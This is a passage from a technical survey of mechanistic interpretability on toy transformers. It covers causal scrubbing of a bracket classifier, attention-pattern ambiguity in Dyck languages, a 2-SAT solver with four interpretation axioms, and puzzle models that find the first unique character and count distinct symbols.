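| In addition, head 0.0 encodes those totals along a single direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
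| First-bracket version, with head 2.1 reading a separate test result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a corrected tally | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Single-direction totals and corrected tally together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% came from strings such as )(() that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but begin with a closing one. The first hypothesis treated these strings as interchangeable with balanced ones, but head 2.0 treated them as unbalanced. The researchers say nobody would have suspected this omission from the 88% alone.

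The corrected tally accounts for head 0.0's giving some attention to earlier brackets. At position 4 of `)(()`, one-third of the earlier brackets are opening, compared with two-thirds of the rest. If 30% of the attention goes to the earlier part, the tally is 0.57 instead of 0.67, which is still above 0.5. When a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the verdict never changes as long as each earlier bracket gets less weight than each later one. The correction matters for the score because the test for head 2.1 draws the input at each position from a different string, and one false sign of imbalance among up to 40 inputs is enough to make the model reject a balanced string.

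Another open question concerns strings that fail only because a bracket closes too early. Head 2.0 should give evidence for balance on these strings, but it gave evidence against balance on about half of them. Preliminary evidence suggests that head 1.1 detects some of these failures and passes that information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. The tested hypotheses leave out this route. Such strings were rare in the random test data, so errors on them barely change the score.

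The percentages are hard to interpret in other ways too. When the researchers gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 the output of head 0.0 from a random string, the model still recovered 84% of the loss, so only four of the 88 points support the claim that these heads read the tally. In another test, a more specific claim about what head 2.1 reads raised the score from 77% to 84%. The researchers rejected this gain as an artefact because the extra claim let them draw parts of the same input from different strings, which diluted the stray signs of imbalance.

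The scale makes the hypotheses look better than they are, a problem Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about for confident models. Always predicting a 26% chance of balance, the true frequency, gives a loss of 0.57, while the most complete hypothesis has a worse loss of 1.22. If 0% were set at the loss of this constant prediction, the best hypothesis would fall from 93% to 48% and the most complete one would score below zero. The explanation is still informative, since its 82% accuracy beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method, a team member wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers.

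### Many attention patterns for one language

The account of head 2.1 rests partly on where it attends. Wen and colleagues (2023) showed that an attention pattern can establish little by itself. They studied bounded Dyck languages, which have several types of bracket and a limit on how deeply brackets can nest. Counting each type is no longer enough, because ([)] is invalid even though its counts balance. After ([], the only valid closing bracket is ), so the model needs the type of the last bracket still open. The obvious way to find it is for a head to attend to that bracket.

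Their analysis covers a two-layer transformer whose first layer supplies the type and depth of each bracket. The single head in the second layer doesn't have to find the open bracket. It only has to make every completed pair cancel out. Let $s(q,o)$ and $s(q,c)$ be the attention scores that a query $q$ gives to an opening bracket and its partner, and let $v_o$ and $v_c$ be what the OV circuit writes for them. The condition is

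$$e^{s(q,o)}\,v_o + e^{s(q,c)}\,v_c = 0$$

Completed pairs must cancel exactly because a string can contain any number of them. In ([][][] only the round bracket still needs closing, however many square pairs follow it. If each pair left a remainder, the remainders would add up and eventually outweigh the round bracket's contribution. For strings of limited length, approximate cancellation is enough.

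The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the query, so the condition can hold for every query only if the difference between $s(q,o)$ and $s(q,c)$ is always the same. This still leaves a lot of freedom, as three invented heads show. The table gives their attention weights when they read ([] from its last position.

| Bracket | Head that finds the open bracket | Uniform head | Head that favours completed pairs |
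|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| [ | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ] | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Suppose each head writes $a$ for the round bracket and $b$ for the opening square bracket. For the closing square bracket, the first two heads write $-b$ and the third writes $-b/2$. The square brackets then cancel in all three heads, leaving $0.98a$, $0.33a$ and $0.10a$ respectively. LayerNorm rescales these to the same length, so the next component gets the same information from each. The third head gives the least attention to the round bracket, the only one whose contribution remains, so anyone reading its attention pattern would draw the wrong conclusion about which bracket matters.

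Wen and colleagues also trained models of this kind and found that ordinary training reaches very different solutions, even when the architecture is tightly restricted. Models that solved the task often had second-layer patterns that didn't look like a search for the open bracket. *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-layer model as further evidence for this finding. The model decides whether a string has more 1s than 0s, and its heads could still separate the two cases almost perfectly when the researchers varied the ratio of attention on 0s to 1s between 0.1 and 10.

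These results concern methods that examine one component in isolation, but interventions on the running model can still distinguish the three invented heads. If we delete what each head reads from the closing square bracket, the first head's output hardly changes. The uniform head now writes $0.33a+0.33b$, and the third writes $0.10a+0.30b$, in which the irrelevant square bracket outweighs the round one. Replacing the square pair with a pair of another type barely changes any of the outputs. The two interventions show that completed pairs have almost no effect on any of the three heads' outputs, and that only the uniform and third heads achieve this by cancellation.

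### Predicting a rule from a pattern

A pattern may help predict what a model will do even if it doesn't identify the mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 bracket classifiers with one to three layers. Every unbalanced string in training had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get perfect accuracy by checking only whether the numbers matched. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers but also a bracket that closed too early. A model that had learned both conditions for balance would reject them all.

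One-layer models never learned the second condition, while models with two or three layers learned it in only some runs. This fits Redwood's model, where one layer has to compute a tally at every position before a later layer can look for failures. On the test strings, some one-layer models followed a third rule, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for the training strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the unbalanced ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models suppress it on familiar input. Redwood's model may have learned its separate check of the first bracket in a similar way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

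Li and colleagues then looked for heads whose attention from the final token distinguishes positions where the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones from all other positions. A head had to do this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Models with such a head on ordinary strings usually rejected the test strings, so the attention pattern predicted which rule a model followed.

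Ablation showed that the heads didn't always implement the rule they predicted, and some worked against it. In those cases, a researcher who saw the pattern would be right about the model's behavior but wrong about the head's function. The experiments also weaken the case for relying on interventions alone, because the effect of ablating a head on ordinary strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on the test strings. Redwood's scores come from random strings too, and they exclude the adversarial strings in the training data because the model struggled with them.

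### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

In a second classifier with MLPs, the attention patterns reveal only the first half of the algorithm. The classifier's inputs are logical formulas such as $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$, where each variable is true or false, $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Each pair in parentheses is a clause, and its two entries are literals. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true, and the 2-SAT problem is to decide whether such an assignment exists. The formula above is satisfiable because both clauses are true when $x_0$ is true and the other two variables are false.

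Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. They used 60% of a dataset of one million satisfiable and one million unsatisfiable formulas for training. The model has a causal mask, with one attention head in layer 0 and four in layer 1. It gives its answer at the colon that ends each formula. Its accuracy was 99.76% on the formulas not used for training.

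In layer 0, the second literal of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the first literal, while most other tokens attend to the first token by default. In layer 1, the colon token attends mostly to the second literals of the ten clauses. Palumbo and colleagues infer that layer 0 parses the formula and stores each clause at its second literal, and that layer 1 then collects the clauses by V-composition.

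The colon can attend to the same positions whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the attention patterns don't show what the model does with the ten clauses it has collected. Palumbo and colleagues therefore examined the second MLP and found that 34 of its 512 neurons evaluate the formula. They fitted decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions) to describe when these neurons are active, and compared the trees with simpler descriptions that use only "or". They concluded that the model tests different assignments to check whether any satisfies the formula.

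A hand-built version shows how attention and MLPs can share this work. For each of the 32 possible assignments to five variables, it proceeds as follows:

1. The layer-0 head brings the two literals of a clause together. An MLP neuron computes $\max(0, f_1+f_2-1)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1 if the corresponding literal is false under the assignment and 0 if it is true. The result is 1 only if the whole clause is false.
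2. A layer-1 head averages the results over the ten clauses. Multiplying by ten gives $n$, the number of false clauses.
3. A neuron in the second MLP computes $\max(0, 1-n)$, which is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise.
4. The output layer adds up these neurons and answers "satisfiable" if the sum is above zero.

The example formula has three variables and therefore eight assignments, and $n$ is 0 for five of them, 1 for two and 2 for one. The sum is 5, so the formula is satisfiable. In this design, the layer-1 attention pattern is the same for every formula, and all the logic is in the MLPs. The trained neurons may not each correspond to a single assignment.

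Trying every assignment works only because five variables have just 32 of them. With 20 variables there would be more than a million. Known algorithms solve 2-SAT in polynomial time, but a model trained on five variables has little need to learn one.

### Four tests for an interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues wanted a general standard for judging such explanations. They treat an interpretation as a program with the same number of steps as the model, for instance one per layer. The program works on symbols, such as a list of clauses. Abstraction functions convert the model's activation vectors into symbols, and concretization functions convert symbols back into activation vectors. The interpretation must satisfy four axioms.

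| What the test compares | All steps up to a given one | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| Final answer | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

For prefix equivalence, the program and the model both start from the formula, and after each step the program's symbols must match those read from the model's activations. For component equivalence, the program starts from the symbols read from the model's previous activations, so the test covers only one step. The two replaceability axioms put the program's result back into the model. For example, the program parses the formula, the concretization function turns the clauses into activations at the second literals, and layer 1 continues from there. The model must then give the same answer as before.

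Each axiom only has to hold for at least $1-\epsilon$ of random formulas, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error rate. To check their interpretation of the solver, Palumbo and colleagues estimated the actual error rate on test formulas, with a confidence interval, and concluded that the interpretation satisfies all four axioms.

Testing steps together matters because small errors can accumulate. If each of three steps is wrong on 2% of formulas, the whole program could be wrong on up to 6%. Losses added up similarly for Redwood's bracket classifier, where the hypotheses about the totals and about early closing brackets had losses of 0.53 and 0.68 separately and 1.22 combined, almost exactly the sum. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' well-known analysis of a modular addition model gave the required kind of evidence for single steps but not for steps in sequence.

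Any correct 2-SAT program agrees with this model on 99.76% of the test formulas, whether it tries every assignment or uses the faster method. Finding out which method the model uses therefore requires comparing its intermediate steps with those of each program.

That comparison depends on the translation functions. Palumbo and colleagues liken abstraction functions to probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Critics of probes object that a probe may learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the model. An abstraction function powerful enough to solve the formula from a list of clauses could likewise output "satisfiable" after layer 0, when the model has only parsed the input. The replaceability axioms offer some protection, since layer 1 needs activations it can use. Palumbo and colleagues consider the four axioms necessary but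 say they may not always be sufficient.

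## Finding the first unique character

The transformer in the August 2023 puzzle of McDougall's series has no MLPs, so its attention heads have to do the computation that heads and MLPs share in the bracket and 2-SAT classifiers. The model reads a string of letters and, at every position, outputs the earliest letter that has occurred exactly once so far.

| Letters read so far | Letters that occur exactly once | Answer |
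|---|---|---|
| a | a | a |
| a b | a, b | a |
| a b b | a | a |
| a b b c | a, c | a |
| a b b c a | c | c |
| a b b c a d | c, d | c |

The fifth row shows why one layer of comparisons isn't enough. The second a rules out a, and b is already ruled out because it has occurred twice. A layer-0 head at the fifth position can compare the current a with each earlier letter, but it can't compare the two b's with each other. A layer-0 head at the third position can compare them and record there that b has occurred before. A layer-1 head at the fifth position can then read that record. The record has to be at the second b because the causal mask prevents the first b from receiving information about later letters.

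The model must raise b's logit when b appears once and lower it when b appears twice. Simply averaging the letters wouldn't do this, because a second b would push the average in the same direction as the first.

McDougall's model has two layers with three heads each, a causal mask and LayerNorm. Every string uses the letters a to j and starts with a question mark, where the correct output is also a question mark. He trained the model on all positions at once for 50 epochs and kept the version with the highest accuracy, about 99%. For comparison, always answering with the first letter would be right at 65% of positions in random ten-letter strings of these letters.

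McDougall's solution divides the model's paths to the logits into two types. Some suppress letters that have occurred more than once, and others boost letters likely to be the first unique one.

### Duplicate-token heads

The suppressing paths start with duplicate-token heads in layer 0. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT 2* defines these as heads that give almost all their attention to earlier copies of the current token. For example, in A B A, such a head attends from the second A to the first. The head only has to compare the two tokens' embeddings, so it can work in layer 0.

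The second A's embedding already identifies the letter, but when a head copies the first A there, the copy adds the information that the letter has occurred before. Later heads can use this information if the head's OV circuit writes the copy in a different direction from the embedding.

Language models also have such heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a model's weights into small components and uses them to trace head 3.0 of GPT-2 Small. When the name John occurs twice, a component that responds mainly to "John" contributes most to the attention from the second John to the first, and ablating it greatly weakens that attention. Another component, on the head's output side, responds to repeated tokens in general. Of all the components tested, it best matched a probe trained to detect duplicate tokens and was the second-best match for a probe for duplicate names. The head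 therefore finds the earlier copy and writes a signal that the token is repeated. Merullo and colleagues cite the connection from this head to head 7.9 as an example of V-composition.

### Paths that suppress repeated letters

McDougall illustrates suppression with heads 0.2 and 1.0 and the letter a. The second and third a's in a string attend back to the first a in head 0.2. At later positions, head 1.0 attends to these repeated a's and lowers a's logit. It uses the output of layer 0 in two ways:

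1. In K-composition, the output changes the keys at the repeated a's, so head 1.0 attends to them more. Its OV circuit turns the letter a there into a lower logit for a.
2. In V-composition, the output is also part of what head 1.0 moves, and this lowers a's logit further.

With $u_a$ for the row of the unembedding that gives a's logit, the two matrix products are

$$\text{K: } e_i^T\,W_{QK}^{1.0}\,W_{OV}^{0.2}\,e_a \qquad\qquad \text{V: } u_a\,W_{OV}^{1.0}\,W_{OV}^{0.2}\,e_a$$

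For suppression, the first should be positive and the second negative.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two interact. Suppose the model has read ? a b a c, and head 1.0 attends from c. Its attention score is 3 for the question mark, the resting position, and 0 for every letter. K-composition then adds 6 to the score for the second a. Attention to either a lowers a's logit by 10 times the attention weight on that position, and the signal from head 0.2 lowers it by a further 5 times the weight on the second a.

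| Run | Attention to the two a's | Change through the letter itself | Change through head 0.2's signal | Total change in a's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | −9.5 | −4.7 | −14.2 |
| Head 0.2 removed, patterns frozen | 0.95 | −9.5 | 0 | −9.5 |
| Head 0.2 removed, patterns recomputed | 0.08 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The path expansion would assign −9.5 to the path through head 1.0 alone and −4.7 to the virtual head made of 0.2 and 1.0. This split makes head 0.2 look responsible for only a third of the suppression, but removing that head eliminates nearly all of it. The V-composition term also depends on K-composition. Without the 6 points that K-composition adds, the second a would get only 0.04 of the attention, and the V-composition term would lower a's logit by 0.2.

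### Paths that boost likely answers

After a b b c a d, both c and d have occurred once, and the model has to rank c above d. Suppression alone doesn't do this, but the boosting paths favour early letters.

Layer-0 heads attend to early letters that differ from the letter at the current position. These letters are more likely to be the right answer, because an early letter comes before most of its competitors and a mismatch with the current letter means the early letter has not just been repeated. At the second position, this evidence is conclusive, because the first letter is correct exactly when the second differs from it. The evidence is weaker at later positions, where the current letter rules out only one possible repetition.

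Layer-1 heads collect this evidence by V-composition. In layer 0, many positions attend weakly to an early letter. A layer-1 head then attends weakly to many of those positions, and the virtual head's weight on the early letter is the sum over these routes.

Suppose a ten-letter string starts with c and has no other c. In layer 0, each of the nine later positions attends to the c with weight 0.2. In layer 1, a head at the last position attends to each of those nine positions with weight 0.1. Each route from the c through one of the nine positions to the layer-1 head then has a weight of 0.02, and the nine routes together have a weight of 0.18. If the virtual OV circuit raises c's logit by 20 times this weight, each route adds 0.4 and all nine add 3.6, which multiplies c's odds against any other letter by about 37.

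The boosting paths alone can't rule out repeated letters. If one of the nine later letters were another c, that position would no longer attend to the first c, but the other eight would still add 3.2. The boost would fall by only 0.4, so the model would need a suppressing path to reject c.

### Why attention plots hide the boosting paths

Suppression is easy to see in attention plots because a repeated letter attends strongly to its earlier copy, and a layer-1 head then attends strongly to the repeated letter. In the boosting example, the plots would show many weights, all of them only 0.1 or 0.2, and someone looking for strong connections could easily dismiss them as noise. The plots also don't show whether attending to a letter raises or lowers its logit.

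McDougall found the boosting paths by separating out each path's contribution. With three heads in each layer, the model has 16 paths to the logits: the direct path, six through a single head, and nine through one head in each layer. Because the alphabet is small, he could plot how much each OV circuit raises or lowers every letter's own logit. Often the same path had positive values for some letters and negative values for others.

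McDougall then calculated what each path contributed on actual strings. In one example, c comes first and remains the correct answer for much of the string. The paths that raised the logit for c most were the ones expected from the plot of the weights. He cautions that the scales in one of his graphs may be slightly off, but the comparison depends only on relative sizes.

This comparison is good evidence for the boosting paths, whose effect comes from the content they move. It's less informative about suppression, which also depends on K-composition. Attention plots and path contributions each miss a different part of this mechanism.

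### One pair of heads with two functions

Head 0.2 attends from repeated a's to the first a, and from other positions to early c's. Head 1.0 collects both kinds of information, and the two heads' shared OV circuit lowers the logit for a and raises the logit for c.

A single pair of heads can do this because its weights can treat each letter differently. The QK circuit of head 0.2 can score a match higher when the source is "a" and a mismatch higher when the source is "c". The virtual OV circuit can have a negative entry for "a" and a positive one for "c". Head 0.2 is therefore a duplicate-token head for "a" but not for "c".

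Methods that give one number for each pair of heads can hide such a division. If the pair lowers a's logit by 5 and raises c's by 5, the average change is zero. A composition score has no sign, so it wouldn't reveal the opposite effects either. Without head 0.2, the model could also make two kinds of error, naming a after it has occurred twice and failing to name c when c is correct. A fall in overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish them.

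Language models can also use information about repetition in opposite ways, but through different heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares a task that asks for the colour of an object mentioned earlier with the sentence-completion task about John and Mary that Merullo and colleagues used. In the colour task, the repeated object name helps later heads find the token to copy. In the sentence-completion task, the repetition of John's name makes later heads attend to it less.

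### The division of the alphabet

The layer-1 heads divide the whole alphabet among themselves, with each letter belonging to exactly one head.

| Layer-1 head | Letters it boosts and suppresses |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | a, c |
| 1.1 | d, e, f, j |
| 1.2 | b, g, h, i |

The softmax may explain why the heads divide the letters. If all ten letters had occurred twice and one head had to suppress them all, it could give each second occurrence only a tenth of its attention. With the learned division, head 1.0 can give half of its attention to each of its two letters, and the other heads can give a quarter to each of their four. Symbols could compete for attention in the same way in Bau Lab's later counting model. *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, an analysis of that model, reports that it has four heads per layer for ten symbols.

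McDougall suspects that a more even division of three, three and four letters would work better. Only four letters, rather than eight, would then be in a group of four. He adds that the transformer could have implemented many better algorithms than the one it learned, and that the tendencies of training also influence which algorithm a model learns.

### Looking for strings that fool the model

McDougall knew that the model had weaknesses and left them in. The challenge was to explain how the model solves the task rather than list its failures, but he suggested that strings designed to fool it could help people understand it. Solvers had to describe the QK and OV circuits and support their account with evidence such as ablations or logit attribution. Using that account to construct difficult strings was optional. He judged the submissions by Andy Arditi and Connor Kissane joint best for their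 thorough, rigorous analysis.

The division of the alphabet suggests one way to construct such a string. Take a string of eight d's, two e's and one a:

$$d\;d\;d\;d\;d\;d\;d\;d\;e\;e\;a$$

The correct answer at the end is `a`. Head 1.1 has to suppress both `d` and `e`, but `d` has seven repeated occurrences and `e` has only one. If the head attends equally to all eight, `e` gets an eighth of its attention. Suppose full attention would lower `e`'s logit by 10. An eighth of the attention would lower it by only 1.25. If `e`'s earlier position gives it a lead of 2 over `a`, the model still incorrectly predicts `e`.

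Replacing every d with g is a useful control. The new string has the same pattern of repetitions and the same correct answer, but head 1.2 handles g, so head 1.1 can give all its attention to the repeated e. That lowers e's logit by the full 10, leaving a with the highest logit. If the model fails on the string with d's and succeeds on the one with g's, a likely cause is that d and e compete for head 1.1's attention. If it does equally well on both, either the head doesn't divide its attention in this way or other paths compensate. As with near-palindromes, random test strings would almost never include such cases, so the model's 99% accuracy is little evidence of how it handles them.

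## Counting distinct symbols

McDougall's model divides its letters among the layer-1 heads, and a puzzle model from 2026 divides its ten symbols the same way. But the heads in the 2026 model seem to use different methods for different groups of symbols. For one group, the layer-0 heads count by weakening the query of a head in a later layer.

The task in Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), the puzzle for May 2026, is to count the different symbols in a string of ten letters, each from a to j. For example, the answer for c a e h a b d h c e is 6.

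The model reads a start token, the ten symbols and an answer token, and outputs the count at the answer token. It has two layers of four heads, a residual stream of width 32 and a causal mask, but no MLPs, LayerNorm or position vectors. Each head has eight dimensions, and together the heads account for 8,192 of the model's 9,600 parameters. The other 1,408 are in the embedding and unembedding for 22 tokens: the ten symbols, the two special tokens and the ten possible counts.

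The model is right on 100% of held-out strings at every count from 1 to 10. Only ten of the ten billion possible strings have a count of 1, so a random sample would almost certainly contain none of them. The test set must therefore include strings chosen for their count.

Eric Enouen explains the model in his post *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, which links to a notebook with his code. The post has not been peer reviewed, and nobody else seems to have published an analysis that confirms or disputes it. Submissions to the puzzle closed on 31 May, but Bau Lab gives no official solution on the puzzle's page.

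### From presence to a count

To count distinct symbols, the model has to disregard repetitions. A softmax can do this, as in the hand-built palindrome design, where one mismatched pair has nearly the same effect as ten. If a head at the answer position scores b 10 points above the start token and gives all other tokens negligible weight, its output is nearly the same for one b as for ten, but very different when there is no b.

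Ten heads of this kind in a single layer would solve the task without any composition. The puzzle model has only eight heads, so some of them have to handle several symbols.

The results also have to add up to a count, although the model has a separate logit for each possible answer. A simple way to do this is to give the count $n$ the logit

$$\ell_n = n\,t-\tfrac12 n^2$$

where $t$ is the number of distinct symbols. Each symbol present adds 1 to the logit for the count 1, 2 to the logit for the count 2, and so on. The second term is the same for every string. If $t$ is 6, the logits for 5, 6 and 7 are 17.5, 18 and 17.5, so 6 wins. The heads' contributions don't have to be exact, because the answer stays right as long as the errors in $t$ add up to less than 0.5. Enouen describes the learned contributions similarly, as shifts of the logits toward higher counts.

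### Four groups of symbols

According to Enouen, each layer-1 head counts one group of symbols. The type of composition follows from which input of the layer-1 head depends on layer 0, though he doesn't classify the mechanisms by type.

| Symbols | Layer-1 head | How the head counts them | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.0 | Attends to b if it is present | K-composition, possibly unnecessary |
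| f | 1.1 | Attends to f if it is present | K-composition, possibly unnecessary |
| a, h, d, g | 1.2 | Reads a record that layer 0 has left at later positions | V-composition, helped by K-composition |
| c, e, i, j | 1.3 | Attends less to the start token as more of them are present | Q-composition |

To test this division, Enouen replaced each layer-1 head's output with its average. Accuracy fell to 0% on strings containing the head's symbols and stayed at 100% on strings without them. The predicted count fell by roughly the number of distinct symbols in the head's group. This is strong evidence for the division, because if a head had a more general function, replacing its output would also have affected accuracy on strings without its symbols.

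The result also depends on the average he used. A random string contains about 2.6 of the four symbols a, h, d and g. If he had replaced head 1.2's output with its average over random strings, the replacement would have added about 2.6 to the count even when none of the four was present, and the model would have been wrong. The average he used must therefore be close to what the head writes when its symbols are absent.

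### Detecting b and f

In layer 0, b attends only to itself or the start token, and no other symbol attends to b. Nothing about the rest of the string reaches the residual stream at b, which makes b easy for a later head to recognise. Head 1.0 puts all its attention on b if the string contains one and on the start token otherwise. Copying from b instead of the start token raises the count by one.

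Enouen attributes this isolation to strongly negative key scores for b in all four layer-0 heads. That explains why other symbols ignore b, but not why b attends to itself, since the same key should also make b ignore itself. b's query must therefore interact with this key differently than the other symbols' queries do.

The output of layer 0 is part of the key at b, so this is formally K-composition. But that output carries no information from other symbols, and the embedding of b may be enough for head 1.0 to find it. Removing layer 0's output from only the keys would show whether the head needs that output.

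The symbol f is less isolated. It gives 62% of its layer-0 attention to itself and also picks up some information about a, h, d and g. Head 1.2, which counts those four, gives f no attention, so this information doesn't disturb the count. Head 1.1 attends to f if f is present and otherwise to g, d or h, and again the difference in what it copies adds one to the count.

This account doesn't cover the roughly 0.6% of random strings that contain none of f, g, d and h. In those strings, head 1.1 must attend to something else, and what it copies must not change the count.

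### A record of a, h, d and g

Each layer-0 head looks for two symbols, one when it attends from an ordinary symbol and another when it attends from the answer token.

| Layer-0 head | Symbol it finds from later symbols | Symbol it finds from the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | a | i |
| 0.1 | h | j |
| 0.2 | d | c |
| 0.3 | g | e |

The four heads can therefore handle eight symbols between them. The remaining two are b and f, which heads 1.0 and 1.1 detect directly.

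Enouen calls a, h, d and g anchors. Once an anchor has occurred, the matching layer-0 head attends only to that anchor from every later symbol except b and f, and writes to the later symbol's position that the anchor is present. Repeated anchors don't change what the head writes. All copies of a, for example, have the same embedding and no position vector, so a weighted average over three of them is the same as the value for one.

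Assuming that an anchor also leaves a record at its own position, the record for the string c a e h a b d h c e builds up as follows.

| Position | Symbol | Anchors recorded there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | none |
| 2 | a | a |
| 3 | e | a |
| 4 | h | a, h |
| 5 | a | a, h |
| 6 | b | none |
| 7 | d | a, h, d |
| 8 | h | a, h, d |
| 9 | c | a, h, d |
| 10 | e | a, h, d |

Head 1.2 reads a complete record and adds 3 to the count. This is V-composition, because the head moves information from layer 0 to the answer position. The other symbols in the string are b, c and e. Head 1.0 adds 1 for b and head 1.3 adds 2 for c and e, for a total of 6.

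Without position vectors, head 1.2 can't locate the end of the string directly. It uses K-composition instead, with a fuller record giving a position a higher key score. The head doesn't need to attend to the last position, since any position from 7 to 10 in the example would give the same result.

Enouen tested this by controlling where head 1.2 attends. The model's accuracy was 1.000 when he forced the head to attend to the last symbol other than b or f, and 0.002 when he forced it to attend to the first position.

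The second figure is lower than missing anchors alone would predict. In about 2% of random strings, the first symbol already has a complete record, because no other anchor follows it. Early positions must differ from late ones in some other way, unless the test strings had unusually many distinct symbols. For instance, a layer-0 head whose anchor is absent may attend to different symbols early and late in the string.

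### Cancelling a query

Each of the four layer-0 heads responds to a different one of the symbols c, e, i and j. If its symbol is present, the head attends to it from the answer position and adds a vector to the residual stream there, which changes the query that head 1.3 forms.

In the induction circuit based on pointer arithmetic, Q-composition tells a later head where to look. Here, it mainly makes the query weaker. When none of the four symbols is present, the query of head 1.3 strongly matches the key of the start token. Each symbol adds a vector that points almost exactly the opposite way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the reversed query. The query therefore shrinks but hardly turns, and its match with the start token falls:

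| Number of c, e, i and j present | Query–key product with the start token | Drop | Estimated attention to the start token | Estimated contribution to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2 | – | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 0.46 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

Enouen measured the products. Head 1.3 copies information from the start token that favours low counts, so the predicted count rises as the head attends less to that token. The head's contribution therefore depends on c, e, i and j, although the head doesn't have to copy anything from them.

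Enouen doesn't explain why the first drop is so much larger than the others, but the softmax offers a reason. The last two columns come from a rough calculation that assumes the products are measured before the usual division by the square root of the head's dimension, and that the 11 other positions all score zero. For a product $s$, the attention to the start token is then

$$A=\frac{e^{s/\sqrt8}}{e^{s/\sqrt8}+11}$$

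The attention falls by 0.14, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.21, which are much more even steps than those in the products. If we scale these drops so that four symbols add exactly 4, the contributions for one, two and three symbols are within 0.5 of the correct count. If the product instead fell in four equal steps of 3.9, the first symbol would lower the attention by only 0.03, because the softmax is nearly flat there. Its contribution would be 0.19 instead of 1, so the model would not count it. These are only estimates, because the actual attention weights also depend on the scores of the other positions.

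The uneven drops also mean that the layer-0 heads don't just add one fixed vector per symbol, which would make the drops equal on average. One possibility is that heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 partly attend to i when it is the only one of the four symbols present, and switch to their own symbols when those occur. Enouen found that forcing each head to attend to its assigned symbol gave an accuracy of 1.000. The assignment is therefore sufficient, but this result doesn't explain the uneven drops unless we know where the heads attended when their symbols were absent.

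Layer 0 could have counted these four symbols without layer 1, because anything it writes at the answer position also reaches the logits directly. The model seems to make little use of this direct path, since ablating head 1.3 lowered the count by about the number of symbols in its group. The altered stream also feeds the queries of the other three layer-1 heads. Their queries must be insensitive to the change, or their margins must be large enough that it doesn't affect where they attend.

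### An algorithm that treats all symbols alike

The task doesn't require the symbols to be in groups. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, in *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), studied models that output how often each token in a sequence occurs. They distinguish relation-based counting, which compares pairs of tokens, from inventory-based counting, which counts every token in the alphabet and then looks up the relevant count. A model's strategy depends strongly on its size and on how it mixes information between positions. Enouen's account is closer to inventory-based counting, although the model it describes records only whether each symbol is present.

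A hand-built relation-based solution to the Bau Lab puzzle needs just one head per layer:

1. In layer 0, each symbol divides its attention equally between the start token and all copies of itself so far, including its own position. The start token gets 1/2 at a symbol's first occurrence, 1/3 at its second and 1/4 at its third.
2. In layer 1, the answer token uses this difference to ignore repeated occurrences, which is K-composition. It gives the start token ten times as much attention as each first occurrence.
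3. With $k$ distinct symbols, the start token gets a share of $10/(10+k)$. This is 0.91 for one symbol, 0.63 for six and 0.50 for ten, so the output layer can read off the count.

This algorithm would also reach 100% accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model divides its symbols into groups. Enouen's ablations distinguish the two cases, because removing the layer-1 head in the hand-built version would affect every symbol equally.

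### Heads that learn the same count

Zsámboki and colleagues asked whether heads divide the work of counting, using a one-layer model that decides whether a string has more 1s than 0s. The strings also contain 2s, which the model has to ignore. After an equals sign, the model must output 4 if there are more 1s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end-of-sentence token. The training strings had up to 100 each of 0s and 1s, while the test strings had between 151 and 200 of each.

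The experiments mostly used single-layer, attention-only models with 16 heads and a residual stream of width 32, so any division of labour between heads has to occur within that layer.

Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear separator to each head's output to test whether it contained the answer in an easily readable form. For about half the heads, the separator distinguished the two cases with over 98% accuracy. For about 40%, it did no better than chance, and the few others were in between. Combining two heads rarely gave a better result than using the stronger one alone. They conclude that the heads act as a "pseudo-ensemble", in which all work on the same problem.

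The successful heads attended about equally to 0s and 1s and at least ten times less to 2s. If a head ignores the 2s, its output lies between the values for 0 and 1, at a point given by the share of attention on 1s:

$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+r\,n_0}$$

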